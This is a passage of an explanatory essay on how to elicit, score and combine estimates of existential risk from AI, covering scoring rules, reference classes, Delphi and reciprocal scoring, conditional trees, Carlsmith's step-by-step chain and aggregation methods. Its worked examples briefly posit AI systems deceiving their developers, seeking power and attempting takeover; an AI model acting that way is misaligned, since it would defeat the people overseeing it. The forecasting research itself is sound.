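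Reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently to change how it feels. For example, a frightened forecaster could imagine advising a stranger on the same question. In experiments that Renata Heilman and colleagues published in 2010, people who reappraised fear or disgust took more risks in a game, while people who hid their feelings did not. This shows that reappraisal can change behaviour, but not that it helps people estimate risks more accurately.

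Such methods may also be used mostly by frightened people, who have the most reason to seek relief. Few enthusiasts will try to calm their excitement before estimating the risk. If only frightened people use the methods, the average p(doom) will probably fall whether or not it was too high.

### Why the skill may not reach extinction

Morewedge and colleagues used four methods in their games: warning people about a bias, telling them which way it pushes their answers, giving feedback, and coaching them over many examples. Only the warning is easy to apply to p(doom), because trainers don't know whether a given person's estimate is too high or too low and can't give feedback on it.

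Even large numbers of rare events that people can observe provide little feedback. If an event has a 1% chance in each of 300 independent cases, the probability that it never happens is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. In general, it takes about 3/q cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability q at least once. For a probability of 1 in 1,000, that is 3,000 cases. For 1 in 30 million, the graduates' lower estimate of extinction from AI, it is 90 million.

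The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to care about small probabilities. In its simpler form, the penalty is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (The tournament's version doubles this.) If the event doesn't happen, the penalty for a forecast of 1% is only 0.0001 higher than for a forecast of zero. The training in the tournament improved early forecasts by about 0.02 on this scale, 200 times as much.

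In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic score instead. Its penalty is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table compares the two scores.

| | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1%, no event | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Forecast of 1 in a million, no event | Almost 0 | 0.000001 |
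| Forecast of 1%, event happens | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| Forecast of 1 in a million, event happens | 1.00 | 13.8 |
| Average cost of saying 1 in a million when the true chance is 1% | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| Average cost of saying 60% when the true chance is 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for mistaking a 50% chance for 60% is 100 times the penalty for mistaking a 1% chance for one in a million, but under the logarithmic score, the first penalty is only a quarter of the second. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

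But a better scoring rule can't make up for a lack of events. If none of the 300 events happens, the person who said one in a million will score better than the person who correctly said 1% under either rule. An infinite penalty also couldn't be applied after human extinction, because nobody would be left to apply it.

Some people would penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimating has worse consequences. Karger and his co-authors oppose this. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide how cautious to be. If officials ignore every risk below 1%, researchers should explain why smaller risks matter rather than inflate the forecasts. Rewarding exaggeration would add another upward distortion to the ones people already suspect.

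The paper also proposes letting forecasters practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. A computer could run thousands of imaginary pandemics or climates in an afternoon, giving people the feedback that history can't provide. Some worlds would be stable and others would contain runaway processes, and forecasters would learn to tell them apart. The method is untested, and the paper acknowledges a century of research showing that skills are hard to transfer even between problems that look fairly similar. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) is more pessimistic about general brain training, concluding that on average it has no effect on skills unlike the ones practised. Forecasting lessons are more specific, but the simulated worlds would also reflect their designers' beliefs about which processes run away.

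### Choosing a reference class for AI

Starting from base rates may be the most useful habit the Good Judgment Project taught. In its final year, trained forecasters recorded which lessons they had used, and the forecasts that cited comparison classes were more accurate than others. This may be partly because easier questions have more obvious comparisons. Deaths in the China Sea have a fairly natural base rate, but forecasters have no agreed set of past events to compare with superhuman AI.

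Sceptics often compare AI with earlier technologies that people feared, or with failed predictions of the end of the world. People who are more concerned compare it with the arrival of a more capable species or civilisation, which has often been disastrous for those already there. Each side can accuse the other of choosing a reference class that gives the answer it wanted. Sceptics can object that AI isn't a species competing for territory, and their opponents can object that earlier technologies such as electricity couldn't make plans. People on LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

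Even within one class, the estimate depends on how people count. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for events with little history, says that if something has happened s times in n cases, its probability in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose a sceptic counts 20 world-changing technologies, none of which caused human extinction. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next one will. If the sceptic counts 1,000 major inventions instead, the rule gives about 0.1%. Both counts describe the same history, and they share a weakness, since nobody would have survived to count a technology that did cause extinction.

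A careful person might give some weight to both sides' classes. Suppose a woman thinks the class of inventions implies a 0.1% chance of extinction and the class of more capable newcomers implies 30%. If she gives the second class a weight of 1%, her estimate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%.

If she gives it 10%, her estimate is about 3.1%. The two estimates happen to be close to the medians of the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament. So two people could agree on both base rates, and that AI is mostly like other inventions, yet give estimates that differ by a factor of eight. Training people on geopolitical questions doesn't teach them whether the weight should be 1% or 10%.

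Forecasters can still guard against choosing a reference class for its convenient answer. They can list the classes they consider relevant before working out what each implies. They can also ask what else a class predicts, since someone who uses it only for the question of extinction may have chosen it for its answer. Someone who relies on the world changing slowly should have expected slow progress in AI, so the superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks count somewhat against that class. Someone who relies on the fate of species that met more capable rivals should explain which resources AI would compete for and why people couldn't share them.

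### Which practices deserve confidence

No trial has shown that any of these methods makes estimates of worst-case AI outcomes more accurate. Training people to notice the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, is the safest choice, because the fallacy is an error whatever the true probabilities are. People who notice it still have to work out which of the two estimates to change.

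There is good evidence that base rates and practice with feedback improve forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or so. They should help with the part of p(doom) that depends on how fast AI develops. Suppose a man gives superhuman AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does, for a total of 2%. If practice leads him to raise the first figure to 60%, his total becomes 3%. But if the second figure should have been 50%, the total should be 30%, and he would not have learned that from practice on AI benchmarks.

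Research supports considering the opposite as a way to read new evidence fairly, so it is worth using on individual studies of AI. Its use for arriving at a p(doom) is plausible but less well supported. Naming and reappraising feelings may also help, and have little downside if people on both sides do them, but experiments so far don't show that they make probability estimates more accurate.

Researchers could test the simulated worlds without waiting for a catastrophe. They could train a random half of a group, then ask some members of each half for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage and others for it as "1 in X". If the trained half's answers in the two formats were as far apart as the college graduates' were, the training would not have taught them to judge very small probabilities.

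## Better ways to collect and combine estimates

Training can reduce distortion in people's estimates. Survey designers can also reduce it by changing the questions, what respondents see before they answer, and how they combine the answers into a single number.

### Writing the questions

A question about "an AI catastrophe" leaves each respondent to choose a death toll, a deadline and a rule for when AI is to blame. The two panels whose 2026 figures for catastrophe differed so widely had used very different definitions. Question writers should specify these details, and ask separately about extinction, disempowerment and vast suffering.

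Asking about similar outcomes side by side can also help people notice mistakes. Vasco Grilo, replying to Morris, suggested asking about several levels of population loss between 10% and near-total extinction. Someone who gives 2% both to a loss of at least 99% of humanity and to a loss of at least 99.99994% has implicitly given a 0% chance to a disaster that a few million people survive. Seeing the two answers together might lead them to lower the second.

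The answer format can change estimates a lot, so survey designers should ask for each probability both as a percentage and as "1 in X", then show respondents any mismatch. Stan Pinsent suggested that people first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also proposed checking related answers against each other. For example, someone who puts extinction from biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% is attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and may want to reconsider.

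These checks can make a person's answers consistent without making them accurate. Nobody seems to have shown that they improve estimates of very small probabilities.

### Private answers and anonymous rounds

People should write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. If the ten researchers in the earlier example had answered privately instead of in turn, the organiser would have had ten pieces of evidence rather than two.

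The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used in their survey of AI risks, has experts give estimates in rounds, with anonymous feedback between them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end. Nobody could check which answer was right, so the experts might have converged because they reasoned better or because they moved towards the middle of the group.

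Other trials used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these trials in 2001 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.

The IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant that lets participants talk. Each person studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. Starting with the two extremes encourages people to think of reasons the value could be low or high before they settle on a number. The group then compares the anonymous answers and discusses differences in evidence or in how people read the question. Finally, everyone privately gives a second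 estimate, and the organiser averages these without requiring the group to agree.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than individual answers, and discussion improved the combined answers further.

Neither method can correct an error that everyone already shares in the first round, such as one from a report they have all read. Organisers should publish the first-round answers so that readers can see how much the feedback changed people's estimates.

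### Paying people to predict one another

Organisers can score forecasts on questions that will be answered within a year or two, but according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 different questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. For distant questions such as extinction by 2100, the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts instead.

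In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to aim for accuracy, their best guess about its median should also be their best guess about the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on the method, calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning one that people can settle on without communicating.

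*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports the main experimental test. In early June 2021, its 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. Some could win $100 for accuracy, others could win it for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group could win it only by lottery. Everyone gave a best guess and a range of possible values. The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale.

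| Who made the forecasts | Best guess | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| People paid to match the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| People paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid to match the superforecaster panel did as well on best guesses as people paid for accuracy. They did slightly worse on the whole range, but clearly better than the control group on both measures. However, the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict real outcomes. For extinction, the group being matched would have no outcome to be scored against either, and the experiment can't show whether two groups that only predict each other stay close to the truth.

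A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid-19 deaths, both overall and under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days. The two teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

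But both teams were too optimistic about the total. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The 2020 total was at about their 75th percentile, still within the range they considered reasonably likely. Even so, two independent groups of excellent forecasters can agree and still share an error.

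Critics object that the method pays people to conform. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. To minimise the combined squared error, she should report

(α × her own estimate + π × her guess about the others) / (α + π).

If her own estimate is 20%, she expects the others to say 1%, and she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report 5.75%. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their theoretical model by assuming that each person's own evidence is also their best guide to what others will say. That assumption is reasonable for next month's oil price, but less so for AI, where people have known for years that other groups disagree with them.

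The method also discourages people from using evidence that others lack. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few people know. They suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Larger teams won't help when forecasters keep an alarming fact to themselves because it is confidential or seems too dangerous to share.

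In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 study, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reported and actual beliefs at about 15%. Forecasters may be under more pressure to misreport their p(doom), which some people treat as a sign of loyalty.

An organiser can at least measure the problem by asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the group's median, and paying only for the prediction. But giving more weight to the people who best predict the median would bring back the bias towards popular views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the best predictors gave lower estimates of risk, so giving them extra weight would have lowered the combined estimate whether or not they were right.

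### Conditional trees

Organisers can also look for nearer events that would change people's estimates. To build a conditional tree, an interviewer asks an expert which events by 2030 would most change their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. The expert estimates how likely each event is, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. They can then do the same for earlier events that would make the 2030 event more or less likely.

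Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction at 5%. She sees a 40% chance that AI systems will repeatedly deceive their developers by 2030. This would raise her estimate to 8%, and its absence would lower it to 3%. The figures are consistent, because 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3% = 5%. On average, learning the answer would move her by

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 percentage points.

An attempted AI takeover by 2030 would raise her estimate to 50%, but she gives it only a 1% chance. If there were no attempt, her estimate would fall by less than half a point, so the answer to this question would move it by only 0.9 points on average. A measure that gave extra weight to large changes could reverse the order, so organisers should choose the measure before they see the answers.

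In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The result is promising, but it comes from eight people's predictions about their own reactions, which may be wrong.

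People concerned about AI risk and skeptics also need different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the most important questions tended to be about alignment research for concerned participants, and about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI for skeptics. Near-term economic effects mattered less than their prominence in public debate would suggest.

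Writing the tree in advance could limit the effect of salience. A person who has recorded that a certain test result would raise their estimate from 5% to 8% has reason to be suspicious if headlines about the result later push it to 30%. A sceptic who has recorded the same kind of estimate will find it harder to explain the result away.

Conditional answers can mislead anyone who reads them as statements about cause and effect. A person might think catastrophe more likely if governments require licences for AI, because governments would be most likely to require them after a serious accident, but the licences might still reduce the risk. The Covid-19 study dealt with this by asking people to imagine each policy taking effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

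### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Forecasters often divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, did this for an existential catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
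| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, so the widely quoted 5% is not his later view.

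He had also called the original number unstable. Low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. More openly than most forecasters, he reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood and on which considerations were salient.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares argued that this method pushes the final probability down. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, so the estimate for a chain of n steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. The estimate would then depend largely on how many steps were listed.

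Multiplication itself causes no bias if the conditional probabilities are right. The difficulty is that people may fail to adjust the later steps after assuming the earlier ones. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In the careless world, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and in the careful world each has a 10% chance. Every step looks like 50% on its own, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

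0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

If the first step happens, the world is probably the careless one, so the probability of the second step rises to 82%. If the second step also happens, the probability of the third rises to 89%. Someone who leaves both at 50% will underestimate the risk of all three steps happening by a factor of about three.

Carlsmith had anticipated this worry and tried a shorter chain. Its three steps had probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, for a combined probability of 4.6%, almost the same as before. If the number of steps had determined the answer, the shorter chain should have given a much higher probability. But he acknowledged that he was used to thinking in six steps and already knew what the longer chain implied. Soares got about 77% using three steps and 69% using six. The six-step estimate is lower, as he predicted, but the difference is small compared with the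 gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's.

Another problem is that combining people's answers at each step before multiplying can lose information about who believes what. Superforecasters who went through the six steps in 2023 gave group answers of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, yet their overall figure was 1%. If one person gives 80% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each, their totals are 64% and 1%, which average 32.5%. Multiplying their average answers gives only 20%. Organisers should therefore work out each person's total before combining them.

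The bias can also run the other way. Soares offered an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold, so this figure may be too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related concern, that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe may produce lower risk estimates than asking how they might reach lasting safety.

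Carlsmith's broader defence is that some claims depend on several separate conditions. Being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, is unlikely because each part is unlikely. He thinks AI catastrophe requires at least that powerful AI arrives, that controlling it is hard, and that people fail to do so.

The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a chain whose later steps are all near 50%, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith's total was too low. His later revision doesn't show that either, because new evidence about AI could also explain it. Someone using a chain should write one for catastrophe and another for survival, and look for the reason if the two probabilities don't add up to 100%. Researchers could test the objection by randomly assigning people to estimate the same outcome in one, three or six steps.

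### Turning many estimates into one

Suppose five people put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 23%, and the median is 5%. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, converts each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. Converted back to a probability, the result is about 6%. The table shows what happens when one person changes their answer.

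| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| Lowest estimate becomes 1 in a million | 23% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Highest estimate becomes 99.9% | 25% | 5% | 14% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate but barely changes whether the lowest is 0.1% or one in a million. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both extremes, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. It is therefore the most easily distorted by the "1 in X" format, which led many college graduates to give tiny numbers. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, which protects it from careless answers but also discards any information in those estimates.

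One advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it doubles when shared evidence doubles each person's odds. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities rises only from 23% to 28%, while doubling the odds of a 23% chance would give 38%.

The mean's squared error is always smaller than the average squared error of the people in the group, unless they all agree. In this example, the mean's squared error is 0.05 against an average of 0.17 if extinction doesn't happen, and 0.59 against 0.71 if it does. The mean can therefore be expected to beat the estimate of one person picked at random, although it may not beat the best person's.

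The Good Judgment Project also pushed its combined forecasts closer to 0 or 100% (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). This makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them does. But if they have all read the same few reports, it makes the combined forecast too confident. Squaring the combined odds in the example would turn 6% into 0.4% without any new evidence.

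Organisers should publish the individual answers along with at least two summaries, because a reader who sees only "23%" or only "5%" can't tell that the five people's answers differ by a factor of up to 900.

### Reporting ignorance separately

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts report the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and their ignorance.

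He illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, represents ignorance. A person who assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones would put the probability at 1/3.

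In general, let C be the weight of evidence for catastrophe, N the weight against it and I the ignorance, with C + N + I = 1. Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance. Another who says 25% might mean C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, and regard nearly everything about the question as unknown. Lohn shows that, under the same formula, a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it.

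This would help policymakers decide whether to commission more research or act on what experts already know. It might also make people less likely to say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule something out. But a number that depends on very little evidence is unstable. If the second expert halves C to 0.0005, the probability falls from 25% to 14%, and few people could tell such small weights apart.

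The results also depend on how analysts treat ignorance and conflict. Suppose two independent experts have 15% and 20% certainty in catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight is ignorance, their combined belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%,

and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the belief falls to 3% or 4%. The plausibility is then 4% under one standard rule, which discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what remains, and 32% under another, which counts the conflict as ignorance.

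Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. He argues that the aim is to communicate risk better, so accuracy isn't the only test. Nobody seems to have tested whether policymakers understand the three numbers better than one. A survey could easily ask for all three as well as the probability.

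### Language models as forecasters

Language models might seem ideal respondents because they have no colleagues to impress and can answer the same question thousands of times. The *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of general forecasting questions. It searches the news, makes several forecasts, uses a supervising model to reconcile them and applies a statistical correction.

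Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much such results mean. The human scores date from July 2024 and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also quotes a report in which many forecasters noted that AI does well where data are plentiful and struggles where they are sparse. Forecasts of human extinction have very little data to draw on.

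No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether language models can estimate the probability of very rare disasters. Methods that help them on ordinary questions could even make these estimates worse. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses, found that setting a minimum and maximum forecast was the practice that best distinguished the top bots among the winners of a 2025 competition. A bot with a minimum of 1% could never forecast a lower probability of extinction.

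The same synthesis found that statistical recalibration improved scores. A simple version raises a model's odds to some power. If a power of 1.5 worked best on ordinary questions, the correction would turn 5% into 1.2%, and 0.1% into about 1 in 32,000. Ordinary questions give almost no evidence that the change to the 0.1% estimate is right.

Language models learn from text that contains people's published estimates, so a model's p(doom) isn't an independent opinion. Models could be more useful for finding flaws in a survey before it goes to experts. A designer could give a model hundreds of versions of a question, see which wordings change its answer, and then test the ones that change it most on people.

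### Which practices have the best evidence

The table ranks the practices by how well studies support them, though most of those studies used questions far easier than those about extinction. Exact wording ranks fourth because nobody has measured its effect on accuracy, but it takes little effort, and no other practice works well if respondents are answering different questions.

| Practice | Distortion it addresses | Evidence |
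|---|---|---|
| Combining several people's estimates | One person's mood, errors or favourite story | A mathematical guarantee for the mean, and many forecasting studies |
| Private answers, then anonymous rounds | Conformity, deference and fear of ridicule | Most comparisons favour Delphi; one field trial supports IDEA |
| Scoring short-run forecasts | Careless or self-serving reasoning | A large experiment, on questions lasting under a month |
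| Exact definitions and several formats | Confused outcomes and effects of wording | Strong evidence of the problem, little on the cure |
| Reciprocal scoring | Lack of accountability on distant questions | One large experiment, with a known risk of conformity |
| Conditional trees | Overreaction to news and shifting standards | One small study of expected changes |
| Chains of steps | Vague reasoning and persuasive detail | No direct test, and a plausible downward bias |
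| Separate belief, plausibility and ignorance | False precision | No test on forecasts of AI risk |
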